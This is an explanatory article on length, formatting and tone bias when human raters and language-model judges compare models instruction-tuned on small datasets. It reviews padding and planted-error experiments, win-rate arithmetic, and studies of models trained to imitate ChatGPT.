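# Length and Style Bias in Judging Language Models Tuned on Small Datasets

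## How models tuned on few examples are compared

Length and style bias is the tendency of a judge, either a person or another language model, to prefer a language model's answer because it is longer, better laid out or more confident in tone, beyond what its content warrants. It became a practical problem in 2023, when several research groups reported that a short, cheap round of training on example answers had brought freely available models close to ChatGPT. Most of their evidence came from judges choosing between two answers.

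### Base models and instruction tuning

Developers first train a language model to continue text from an enormous body of writing, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This stage is called pretraining. The resulting base model has a great deal of knowledge, but it has not been trained to answer questions and continues them as it would any other text.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that compares LLaMA-13B, a base model from Meta with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), with Vicuna-13B, the same model after instruction tuning. Both models answered a question about the US Federal Reserve buying bonds, then were asked for three ways this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B gave three variations on "increasing the money supply". Vicuna-13B wrote a short paragraph each on interest rates,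 inflation and employment. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, acted as judge and called Vicuna's answer relevant and accurate. Vicuna's answer is plainly more useful, but it wrongly says that interest rates may go up, when bond purchases push them down.

Instruction tuning further trains a model on requests paired with example answers, adjusting its parameters to make each token of the example answers a little more probable. After a few passes, the model answers new requests in the style of the examples and at a similar length. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) noticed that their model typically wrote shorter answers than ChatGPT because its training examples came from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that wrote short answers. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) removed Stack Exchange answers shorter than 1,200 characters before training on the rest.

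Tuning takes far less compute than pretraining. Pretraining the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA took 82,000 GPU-hours, according to *Vicuna* (2023), the academic group LMSYS's announcement of its model of that name. Taori and colleagues tuned the same LLaMA model in three hours on eight GPUs, or 24 GPU-hours, for less than $100. Generating their 52,000 examples cost more than the tuning, but less than $500.

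If 1,000 examples suffice, the cost falls even further, and the main expense becomes the time spent preparing them. Zhou and colleagues wrote a fifth of their training answers themselves and took most of the others from public websites. A university group or a small company could then change how a model behaves for far less than it cost to build. So could someone with bad intentions, a risk Taori and colleagues acknowledged when they published their method.

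Zhou and colleagues proposed that so few examples might be enough because a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and tuning teaches it which format to use with people. If tuning mostly changes the style of answers, a judge swayed by style will overrate those changes, which makes the theory awkward to test.

### People, judge models and answer keys

The most direct test is to have a person read two answers to the same request, without knowing which model wrote which, and pick the better one or declare a tie. People agree only moderately well on these verdicts. Zhou and colleagues gave a pair of annotators one point for the same verdict and half a point if only one of them called a tie. By that measure, agreement was 82% among crowd workers and 78% among the paper's own authors.

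A strong language model can judge answers in place of people. In the setups Zheng and colleagues describe, the model compares two answers, scores a single answer, or grades an answer using a reference solution. They found that GPT-4 agreed with human voters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. But the order of the answers affected the verdicts. When the researchers swapped two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 24%. To correct for this, they ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

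High agreement with people is only limited evidence that a judge model's verdicts are sound. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, object that researchers validate judge models against human verdicts without asking whether those verdicts measure the right thing. For example, if a judge model shares a human bias toward long answers, that bias will make it agree with people more often.

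Models can instead be compared on benchmarks that are marked against known answers or by a program. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many school and professional subjects, GSM8K has grade-school maths problems, and HumanEval runs the model's code to check whether it works. Good formatting doesn't raise the score on any of them. But Zheng and colleagues point out that base LLaMA models score competitively on such tests while people often dislike their answers to open questions, so the tests miss much of what tuning is meant to improve. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) add that fixed questions can leak into training data and that many real requests have no single correct answer.

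Three judged evaluations come up constantly in this literature.

AlpacaEval gives a model 805 mostly simple instructions, and a judge model compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model. In version 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the reference model. According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, the official leaderboard has not changed since 27 December 2024, so it includes no models from 2025 or 2026.

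MT-Bench consists of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, maths and coding. GPT-4 usually marks the answers out of ten. LMSYS (2024) found that MT-Bench gave a statistically clear order for only 22.6% of the pairs among 20 leading models. Future AGI's *What Is MT-Bench?* lists the benchmark as saturated by May 2026, with the best models scoring about 9.2.

Chatbot Arena, which LMSYS opened in spring 2023, lets visitors type any request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote before the names appear. It was renamed Arena in January 2026. Arena (2026) reports over 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists models added to the text leaderboard as late as October.

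### Win rates and the logistic model

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's, and it depends on how ties are counted. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) had three people compare their model with Alpaca on 160 requests, which gave 63 wins, 64 ties and 33 losses. The win rate is 39% if ties count for nothing, 59% if each counts as half a win, and 66% if ties are left out of the total. Counting wins and ties together gives 79%. LIMA's best-known figure, 43% against GPT-4, also counts wins and ties together.

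Vicuna's well-known claim to "more than 90%" of ChatGPT's quality is a ratio of total scores. GPT-4 scored each answer out of ten on 80 questions, and Vicuna totalled 638 to ChatGPT's 693. In the same test, GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer equal to or better than ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions. Such a ratio means little, since Alpaca-13B earned 83% of Vicuna's total even though GPT-4 preferred Vicuna on more than 90% of the questions.

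People's absolute ratings of answers also drift over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of voters calling both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend, at least in 2024. Choices between two answers therefore seem more comparable over time than absolute ratings.

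To turn votes on many pairs into one ranking, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each language model a single number for its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

where e is about 2.718. A computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Only differences count, so the analyst can set any one model's strength to zero and measure the others from there.

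If two models, A and B, are equally strong, the difference a − b is 0. Since e^0 is 1, A's chance of winning is 1/2, or 50%. If A leads by 1, its chance is 1/1.37, or about 73%, since e^(−1) is about 0.37. A lead of 2 gives 88%, so the second unit adds less than the first. Statisticians call a − b the log-odds because it equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to its chance of losing.

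The original leaderboard in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) used Elo ratings, as chess does. These follow the same curve on a different scale, where about 174 points equal one unit of log-odds. Vicuna-13B was rated 1169 and Alpaca-13B 1008. With a gap of 161 points, Vicuna should win about 72% of the votes that are not ties.

Separate influences can be added together in log-odds. Suppose an analyst can split a log-odds lead of 1 into 0.6 associated with longer answers and 0.4 associated with everything else. Subtracting the 0.6 lowers the predicted win rate from 73% to 60%, though deciding whether all of it should be removed is harder than doing the calculation. Length-controlled AlpacaEval and Arena's style control both use this additive approach. In May 2026, Arena extended it to correct for voters' preference for the answer on the left and for the advantage a model had when an earlier part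 of the conversation came from the same company.

### When a longer answer is a better one

Researchers separate style from substance. Style is an answer's length, layout, tone and wording, to the extent that these can change without changing its claims. Substance is whether the answer is correct, relevant and complete. The two are easy to confuse when answers differ in length.

Someone asks how to stop cut apples going brown. Model A replies: "Toss the slices in lemon juice and keep them in the fridge." Model B replies: "Great question! Browning is a common frustration, but luckily it is easy to prevent. Toss the slices in lemon juice and keep them in the fridge. If you dislike the taste of lemon, soak them for ten minutes in a cup of water with half a teaspoon of salt, then rinse. With these simple tips, your apples will stay fresh and delicious!"

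A judge who picks B because of the salt water has a good reason. B's answer is longer because it includes something useful that A's lacks, and a correction for length should not lower B's score for that.

Without the sentence about salt water, B's answer would give the same advice as A's, in three times as many words. A judge who still preferred it because it was longer would be showing length bias.

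B's longer answer may also reflect a general difference between the models. Perhaps B can supply the fact about salt water and A cannot, and B has more information to give on most other subjects too. Over a thousand questions, B's answers would then be longer and win more often, even if the judge ignored length. If B were limited to 25 words, it could still fit in both methods and should still win. An analyst who subtracts every effect correlated with length would therefore underrate B.

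Votes and word counts could look the same in all of these cases. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to hold something fixed, for instance by padding an answer without adding to its claims. Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* warns that judge models' win rates correlate with length, that human choices show the same pattern, and that nobody had established whether the extra words were useful. Small-data tuning, meaning instruction tuning on roughly a hundred to ten thousand examples, makes the problem worse. Whoever picks the examples also picks the length, so two models tuned from the same base can write very different amounts despite knowing almost the same things.

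### Four claims from 2023

| Model | Announced | Training set | Judge behind the headline claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 13 March 2023 | 52,002 examples with answers by text-davinci-003 | Five student authors, voting blind |
| Vicuna | 30 March 2023 | About 70,000 ChatGPT conversations shared by users | GPT-4 |
| LIMA | May 2023 | 1,000 examples, 750 of them from public websites and 200 written by the paper's authors | Crowd workers, then GPT-4 as a repeat |
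| AlpaGasus | July 2023 | 9,229 of Alpaca's examples, filtered by ChatGPT | GPT-4, with a small human check |

Alpaca, Vicuna, LIMA and AlpaGasus all started from LLaMA base models of various sizes, which have long since been superseded. Only LIMA and AlpaGasus count as small-data tuning. Alpaca and Vicuna used larger datasets, but they established the pattern of tuning a model cheaply and then comparing it with a well-known assistant, and Alpaca became the standard baseline for later models. In Alpaca's own main comparison, which its developers judged, it beat text-davinci-003 by 90 wins to 89.

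The headline claims all rest on a judge's verdicts, not on an answer key. AlpaGasus comes nearest to offering a check, because it also reports benchmark scores. It used ChatGPT to grade each Alpaca example for accuracy from 0 to 5 and kept those scoring at least 4.5, which cut the tuning time for a 7-billion-parameter model from 80 minutes to 14. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model to Alpaca on all four sets of test questions. The model tuned on the smaller set scored lower on MMLU, at 38.8% against 40.9% for the one tuned on the full set, but scored higher on the other three benchmarks by less than a point each.

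The filtering does seem to have helped. A model tuned on 9,000 random Alpaca examples scored lower than AlpaGasus on every benchmark, by 0.2 to 1.9 points at the 7-billion-parameter size. This gain is much smaller than GPT-4's judgments suggested, and GPT-4 is closely related to the model that chose the training data.

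## What judges reward when only the style of an answer changes

Researchers have changed the length, layout or tone of answers and asked judges to compare the altered versions with the originals. This isolates the effect of style only if both versions make the same claims, and in several of the best-known experiments the claims matched only roughly.

### Padding that adds no information

In a simple 2023 test, Zheng and colleagues took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding anything, and put the rephrased list before the original. A five-item list became a ten-item list that made every point twice. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in 2. All three judges called a tie when comparing identical answers, so they weren't simply choosing at random.

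GPT-4 did well, but on only 23 answers, so its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 28%. Padding an answer by making every point twice is also easier to notice than adding a few wordy sentences. Zheng and colleagues didn't show the padded answers to people, so we don't know whether human readers would have done better than GPT-3.5.

A cruder test gave a similar result for GPT-4. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, pasted each of GPT-4's answers three times in a row, and a later version of GPT-4 preferred the ordinary answer more often than not. Word count alone therefore doesn't explain GPT-4's preference for long answers.

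### Planted errors, short answers and bad grammar

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) tested what judges overlook. Wu and Aji had GPT-4 write twelve answers to each of 40 general questions from Vicuna's test set, six of about 100 words and six of about 50. At each length, one answer was correct, one had a minor factual error, one had several minor factual errors and one had several major ones. One answer with major errors, on coping with stress, recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. The other two answers at each length had no factual errors but had the spelling or grammar mistakes of someone learning English. Wu and Aji edited the answers by hand where GPT-4 hadn't followed the instructions.

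The judges were 377 American crowd workers, 20 "experts", GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude-1. The experts had master's degrees from English-speaking countries but no special knowledge of the subjects, and they judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. Wu and Aji turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
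|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| True but ungrammatical, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

Crowd workers barely penalized the errors. By their ratings, a correct 100-word answer would beat one with several major errors only 59% of the time, compared with 83% by the experts' ratings and 97% by GPT-4's. The crowd workers even rated the long answers with major errors above the short correct ones.

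GPT-4 was the best of the four at penalising errors, but it also gave the most weight to length. It rated long answers with several minor errors 110 points above short correct ones, while the experts rated the two almost equally. In GPT-4's explanations, Wu and Aji found cases where it had identified factual errors and still preferred a long answer with several major ones to a short correct one. Human judges declared more ties, which keeps their ratings closer together, so the size of a gap isn't strictly comparable between people and models.

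Only part of this is length bias, because a correct 50-word answer usually contains less information than a correct 100-word one, and the judges were told to consider the level of detail. The grammar comparison isolates style better, because the ungrammatical answers were true and just as long. GPT-4 and Claude-1 both rated them below the answers with major factual errors, while the experts rated them more than 200 points above those answers. Feuer and colleagues later tested model judges with similar edits when they built the benchmark SOS-Bench.

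Asking about one quality at a time fixed much of this for GPT-4. When Wu and Aji asked it only about accuracy, it rated the short correct answers at 1158, the long answers with several minor errors at 993, and the long answers with several major errors at 794. The true but ungrammatical answers rose to 1018. Crowd workers did no better with the narrower question. They rated the accuracy of the short correct answers at 963 and that of the short answers with major errors at 955.

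The judges also agreed with each other much less than the 80% that Zheng and colleagues reported between GPT-4 and people. Wu and Aji measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.11 between GPT-4 and the crowd workers, 0.09 between GPT-4 and the experts, and 0.08 between the two human groups. It was 0.51 between GPT-4 and Claude-1. Wu and Aji point out that the 80% figure leaves out ties and inconsistent verdicts, and that Zheng and colleagues' figure is about 60% when these are included.

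### Confident answers and missed errors

An answer's tone can make people miss errors even when their only job is to find them. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to sound uncertain and defensive in one set of answers and authoritative and persuasive in another, while a third set had no such instruction. Crowd workers marked each answer for particular kinds of error and were asked to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves.

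Crowd workers reported factual errors in 4.3% of the answers generated with no instruction about tone, and the researchers reported them in 20.3%. For assertive answers, the crowd's figure fell to 2.2% while the researchers' rose to 24.6%. For hesitant answers, the figures were 7.1% and 12.5%. So the crowd workers judged the assertive answers the most accurate of the three kinds, although the researchers found errors in them most often.

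Because the tone instruction also changed the substance of the answers, the useful comparison is between the two counts for the same tone. Hesitant answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. The models also refused 24% of requests, up from 3.5%, though Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the counts. The researchers' own count is a weaker standard than an answer key, and they acknowledge that it isn't strictly unbiased.

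Other results in the same paper suggest that crowd workers' general impression of an answer affects how they rate its specific qualities. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer written for a different request. The workers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, although the truth of its claims didn't depend on the request. A separate group gave answers an overall score out of five, and a refusal lowered that score far more than a factual error did. The correlation between assertiveness and overall quality was 0.68, which might mean that assertiveness raises scores or that better answers sound more assertive.

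Complex language had no such effect, as crowd workers reported about as many factual errors in simple answers as in complex ones. The study didn't include model judges, so it can't show whether a confident tone would also have affected GPT-4's judgments. Its results are a reason for caution about other crowd ratings from 2023, including the high ratings for models trained to imitate ChatGPT.

### Desirability and information mass

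Hu and colleagues offer an explanation for why longer answers win. They treat the quality a judge sees in an answer as the sum of two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the probability that a judge will accept the answer. It covers properties such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the answer remains unpredictable to someone who knows the question. It usually grows with length, but repeating the same text adds length without adding information mass.

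To test the two parts, Hu and colleagues had a November 2023 version of GPT-4 answer AlpacaEval's instructions, supply the reference answers and act as judge. They first told it to be illogical, biased, toxic or inconsistent, or to pad its answers with loosely related detail, while keeping the entropy roughly level. Each kind of answer lost to its ordinary answers more often than it won, while answers it was told to make relevant or logical won more often. When they then asked only for more or less detail, concise answers had a win rate of 16% against GPT-4's ordinary answers and detailed ones 66%.

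These results support the idea that both parts matter, but they don't test whether their effects simply add up. The definition of desirability is also close to circular, because a win rate largely measures whether a judge accepts an answer. And entropy can't distinguish useful information from other information, since an invented statistic may be just as unpredictable as a real one.

Asking a model for longer or shorter answers can change its win rate substantially. When Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4 word limits, answers averaging 146 words won 21% of the time against its ordinary ones, which averaged 364. The win rate rose to 63% at 541 words and 71% at 708, then fell to 67% at 913. In another test, they told GPT-4 to be detailed, relevant and logical, and the resulting answers beat its ordinary ones 70% of the time. The same instruction raised GPT-3.5's win rate from 15% to 30%. These changes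 came from prompts alone, without any further training, so a 15- or 20-point gain in win rate after small-data tuning need not mean that the model knows more or reasons better.

Hu and colleagues built AdapAlpaca to reduce the effect of length. It has five sets of GPT-4 reference answers, one for each 200-word range up to 1,000 words, and compares each test answer with a reference from the same range. Twenty-five people who work in technology or research also judged the answers. The table gives win rates for GPT-4's answers, first against the usual references and then against the length-matched ones.

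| Instruction to GPT-4 | People, usual | GPT-4, usual | People, matched | GPT-4, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

Switching from concise to detailed answers raised the win rate by 51 points with human judges and 50 with GPT-4. Matching answers for length cut both gains roughly in half. The rest may remain partly because the 200-word range used for matching is wide enough to pair a 60-word answer with a 190-word one.

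In this study, there was almost no difference between GPT-4 and people in how much they favored long answers, which complicates the usual view that models are easier to fool. In Wu and Aji's experiment, GPT-4 favored long answers much more than people did. The two studies used different versions of GPT-4, different kinds of people and answers of very different lengths, so either result might be the exception.

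Hu and colleagues also criticise AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the result would be if both answers were equally long. The concise answers had a length-controlled win rate of 35%, compared with 11% when people judged them. This gap doesn't show that the length correction is wrong, because the people were comparing answers of unequal length.

Matching reference answers to a model's answers by length can change how large an improvement looks. Hu and colleagues tested Tülu 2, a family of open models, before and after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The 7-billion-parameter model's average answer grew from 204 to 283 words, and its win rate rose by 4.7 points against the usual references and 3.2 points against length-matched ones. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the gains were 8.3 and 7.0 points. Most of the improvement remained after matching,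 though matching also removes any credit a model deserves for covering more material.

### Correlations across training sets

The same pattern appears in unedited answers. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) compares LLaMA models instruction-tuned on different datasets. Judges tended to give higher scores to models whose answers contained more unique tokens.

The choice of tuning dataset affected the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA's judged score much more than its scores on MMLU and grade-school maths. The model had an AlpacaEval win rate of 73.6% against text-davinci-003 after tuning on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, compared with 43.4% after tuning on a mixture of human-made datasets. The first version scored 62.8% on MMLU and 59% on grade-school maths, and the second scored 61.4% and 60%.

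The 30-point gap can't be put down to style alone, because the models learned different skills from their datasets as well as different ways of writing. The model tuned on ChatGPT conversations solved 30.8% of coding problems at the first attempt, against 23.9% for the other model. It did much worse on a test of reading comprehension in several languages, scoring 31.6 against 58.3.

A correlation between answer length and judges' ratings can't show whether judges rewarded the extra words or the content they added. A good source of training answers could make a model both more capable and more talkative. Counting only unique tokens excludes repeated words, but a redundant sentence still raises the count if it uses new synonyms.

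*InspectorRAGet* (2024), which presents a tool for examining evaluation results, finds a strong correlation between answer length and win rate in MT-Bench data for human annotators as well as GPT-4.

### Judges from 2025 and 2026

Most of these experiments used judges that are now obsolete, and newer judges behave differently from them and from one another. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on pairs made up of an answer and a longer version of it. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the longer versions, which were about 2.8 times the original length, and was told to add no new facts. Another set of pairs had the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the code for headings, bold text and bullet points. In the table, 0 means no overall preference and +1 means the judge always chose the longer or the formatted answer.

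| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Llama and the two Gemini models still preferred longer answers. The slightly negative scores for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, since there were only 50 pairs. Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, and every judge preferred the full version at least 88% of the time. So judges that were indifferent to padding could still recognise a more complete answer.

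The preference for markdown was stronger than the preference for length in every judge except Llama, where the two were about equal. Soumik had two annotators judge 30 of the pairs to see whether people shared this preference. They chose markdown 57% of the time, compared with 53% for GPT-4o and 73% to 97% for the other four judges. Two annotators are very few, but the gap between them and those four judges is wide. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict lowered the markdown score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.

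By October 2026, the effect of padding had reversed in some tests. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, with five current ones: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. The judges read pairs of answers to maths and science questions. Both answers reached the right result, but one explained it more clearly.

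Earlier tests padded only the worse answer, so a judge biased against padding looked perfect because that bias led it to the right verdict. Lukassen and colleagues also padded the better answer, and all five current judges switched away from the padded answer often enough to count as biased. The threshold was at least 5 changed verdicts per 100 above the number that change when the same judge sees the same pair twice. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers. All the judges had been instructed to ignore length.

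So a model that has learned to pad its answers might now lose with the newest judges because of the padding that once helped it win. This doesn't correct older results, and AlpacaEval 2.0 still uses GPT-4 Turbo. Some of the padded answers were irritating to read, so a judge looking for clarity might reasonably mark them down.

Tone sways current judges no less than it did those from 2024. Lukassen and colleagues tested this with answers that GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. In the padding and tone tests combined, the share of verdicts for the originally better answer fell from 94–98% to 77–84%. Invented citations also still changed verdicts, usually by turning judges against the answer that contained them, which may be sensible since the citations are fake.

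Emotional tone also affected all eight typed decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested as judges. These models return a probability for each possible verdict instead of writing an explanation, and cost far less to run. When the better answer had the emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%.

Neither Soumik nor Lukassen and colleagues repeated Hosking and colleagues' experiment with a confident tone, so none of this replaces it. Lukassen and colleagues also left out formatting, so the latest evidence on markdown comes from the models of 2025.

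The tone results may partly reflect changes in clarity. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others changed almost none, possibly because GPT-4 Turbo made certain answers less clear as well as more emotional. Human verdicts on the same pairs would help separate the effects of tone and clarity, but Lukassen and colleagues didn't collect any.

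## Models trained to imitate ChatGPT

To measure how much style contributed to the success of cheaply tuned models, researchers have to test the same model with both judges and answer-key benchmarks. Experiments with edited answers can't show this. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) ran both kinds of test on models trained on ChatGPT's answers in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*. They released a first version in May 2023, two months after Alpaca and Vicuna, when many people in the technology industry thought private models like ChatGPT would soon lose their advantage.

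### Building and judging the imitation models

The researchers tried broad imitation, which aims to copy ChatGPT on every kind of request, and targeted imitation, which copies it on a single task. For broad imitation, they gathered ChatGPT answers that people had already posted online. About 50,000 conversations came from ShareGPT, a site where users shared their chats. Another 27,000 answers came from a research dataset comparing ChatGPT with people, and 10,000 came from chatbots on two Discord servers.

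"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" varies the strength of the base model and the amount of training data separately. The base models are GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA. The training data ranges from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

The main targeted dataset was much smaller. The researchers started with ten short trivia questions and their answers. They repeatedly showed ChatGPT five of these and asked for more of the same kind, until they had 6,000. One of the original ten asks for the name of the bird in *The Lion King*, and the answer is just "Zazu".

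To judge broad imitation, 71 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new requests, without knowing which model wrote each answer. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers left out coding questions because crowd workers couldn't review them reliably. GPT-4 also judged answers to the same requests.

### Ratings and test scores

Crowd workers rated about 70% of the 13-billion-parameter model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. LIMA's 43% against GPT-4 also includes ties. GPT-4 favored ChatGPT slightly more than the crowd workers did, but its ratings followed the same trends. Gudibande and colleagues write that the quality of the answers surprised them at first.

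Results on the answer-key benchmarks were very different. On MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K, broad imitation improved little on the base model or made it slightly worse, and adding more imitation data didn't help. The models were also tested on Natural Questions, which asks factual questions with short answers, and on summarizing news articles. The summaries were scored with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

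| Model | Imitation data | Natural Questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 17 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA-7B | Broad | 10 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | Targeted | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA-13B | None | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA-13B | Broad | 15 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | Targeted | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | | 31 | 39.9 |

Broad imitation lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's score on Natural Questions by five points. Targeted imitation instead raised it by seven points, closing almost two-thirds of the gap with ChatGPT, although the targeted dataset had only 6,000 short examples.

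Neither change cleanly measures knowledge. Natural Questions gives credit only for an exact match, and the prompt asked for one or two words. A model trained on long conversational answers may produce the right name but put it in a sentence, and so score nothing. The researchers suspect that conversational training data is poorly suited to these tests. The targeted examples suited the test better because they trained the model to answer in a few words. Since 6,000 trivia questions can't cover much of the test, the model probably got better at producing facts it had already learned.

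Broad imitation raised both LLaMA models' ROUGE-1 scores on summarization, contrary to the paper's statement that it improved none of the benchmarks. The smaller model scored almost as high as it did after targeted training on ChatGPT's summaries of 200,000 passages. ROUGE-1 is a weaker check than the other tests, though, because a summary can share more words with the reference without being more accurate.

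### How closely the models copied ChatGPT's style

Gudibande and colleagues also measured how similar the models' answers were to ChatGPT's after training on 20, 80 and 150 million tokens. They had ChatGPT answer each request twice and compared the two answers to get a rough upper limit on similarity, shown in the last column of the table.

| Measure | LLaMA, untuned | 20 million | 80 million | 150 million | ChatGPT again |
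|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Adds a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation with ChatGPT's answer length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

List use changed most gradually. Untuned LLaMA used a list in only 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did, and the imitation model's rate was still rising at 80 million tokens. By 150 million, the model was almost as consistent with ChatGPT in using lists as ChatGPT was with itself.

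The base model's answers almost never included summary paragraphs. Most of the increase came with the first 20 million tokens, and the final figure of 48% is close to the upper limit of 55%. Word overlap similarly doubled at first and then barely changed.

Before tuning, the lengths of LLaMA's and ChatGPT's answers had a slightly negative correlation, so LLaMA didn't tend to write more where ChatGPT wrote more. After tuning on 80 million tokens, the correlation was almost as high as between two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt. This doesn't show that LLaMA's answers were as long as ChatGPT's, because a model that always wrote twice as much as ChatGPT would have a perfect correlation.

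The models learned the authoritative tone fastest. GPT-4 judged that 57% of the base model's answers had it, compared with 99% after training on 20 million tokens, and more data did not raise the share further.

### A confident wrong answer

One example question was how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE. Both are ways of training a program by trial and error. After each attempt, REINFORCE makes the actions in it more or less likely, depending on how much reward the attempt earned. Actor-critic methods add a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect. The program can then learn from whether an action did better or worse than expected, which makes training less erratic. ChatGPT explained this mostly correctly, with an opening paragraph, a numbered list and a closing summary.

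The imitation model's answer had the same structure. Its list described REINFORCE as having "a separate critic for each action", when standard REINFORCE has no critic, and a separate actor for each action, when there is only one. The third item contrasted learning "the policy and actor" together with learning them separately, but the actor is the policy, the rule for choosing actions. The fourth item again gave REINFORCE a critic.

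Gudibande and colleagues call this answer completely inaccurate, which is a slight overstatement. The opening sentence correctly says that actor-critic methods combine a policy with an estimate of value, but all four of the listed differences are wrong. A reader who didn't know the subject would have no reason to suspect these errors from the layout or tone. Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers missed errors in assertive answers even when asked to find them, and Gudibande and colleagues' workers only had to say which answer was better.

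### Why more imitation data stopped helping

Crowd workers' ratings levelled off early as the amount of imitation data grew, but ratings from both crowd workers and GPT-4 kept rising as the base model got larger. The researchers' explanation, which is close to the one Zhou and colleagues gave for LIMA, is that once a model can answer in ChatGPT's style, more examples add little, while a stronger base model can give more correct answers in the same format. The researchers add that pretraining uses perhaps a thousand times as much text as the imitation data.

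The style measures fit this explanation, because most of them were close to their upper limits by 80 million tokens. The rise with model size also suggests that the judges were not responding to style alone. But larger models might copy style better, and the researchers didn't compare the style measures across model sizes. They tested only three sizes, and the smallest model, GPT-2, came from an older family, so its pretraining differed in more than scale.

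Imitation might also teach a model to guess. Suppose the base model hasn't learned the date of an obscure battle, and an example answer gives it. Tuning on that answer makes the model more likely to give precise dates for other battles, but does little to make those dates correct. Gudibande and colleagues take this idea from John Schulman, then at OpenAI, and others. It could explain part of the decline on Natural Questions, though they didn't test it.

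### What the ratings leave open

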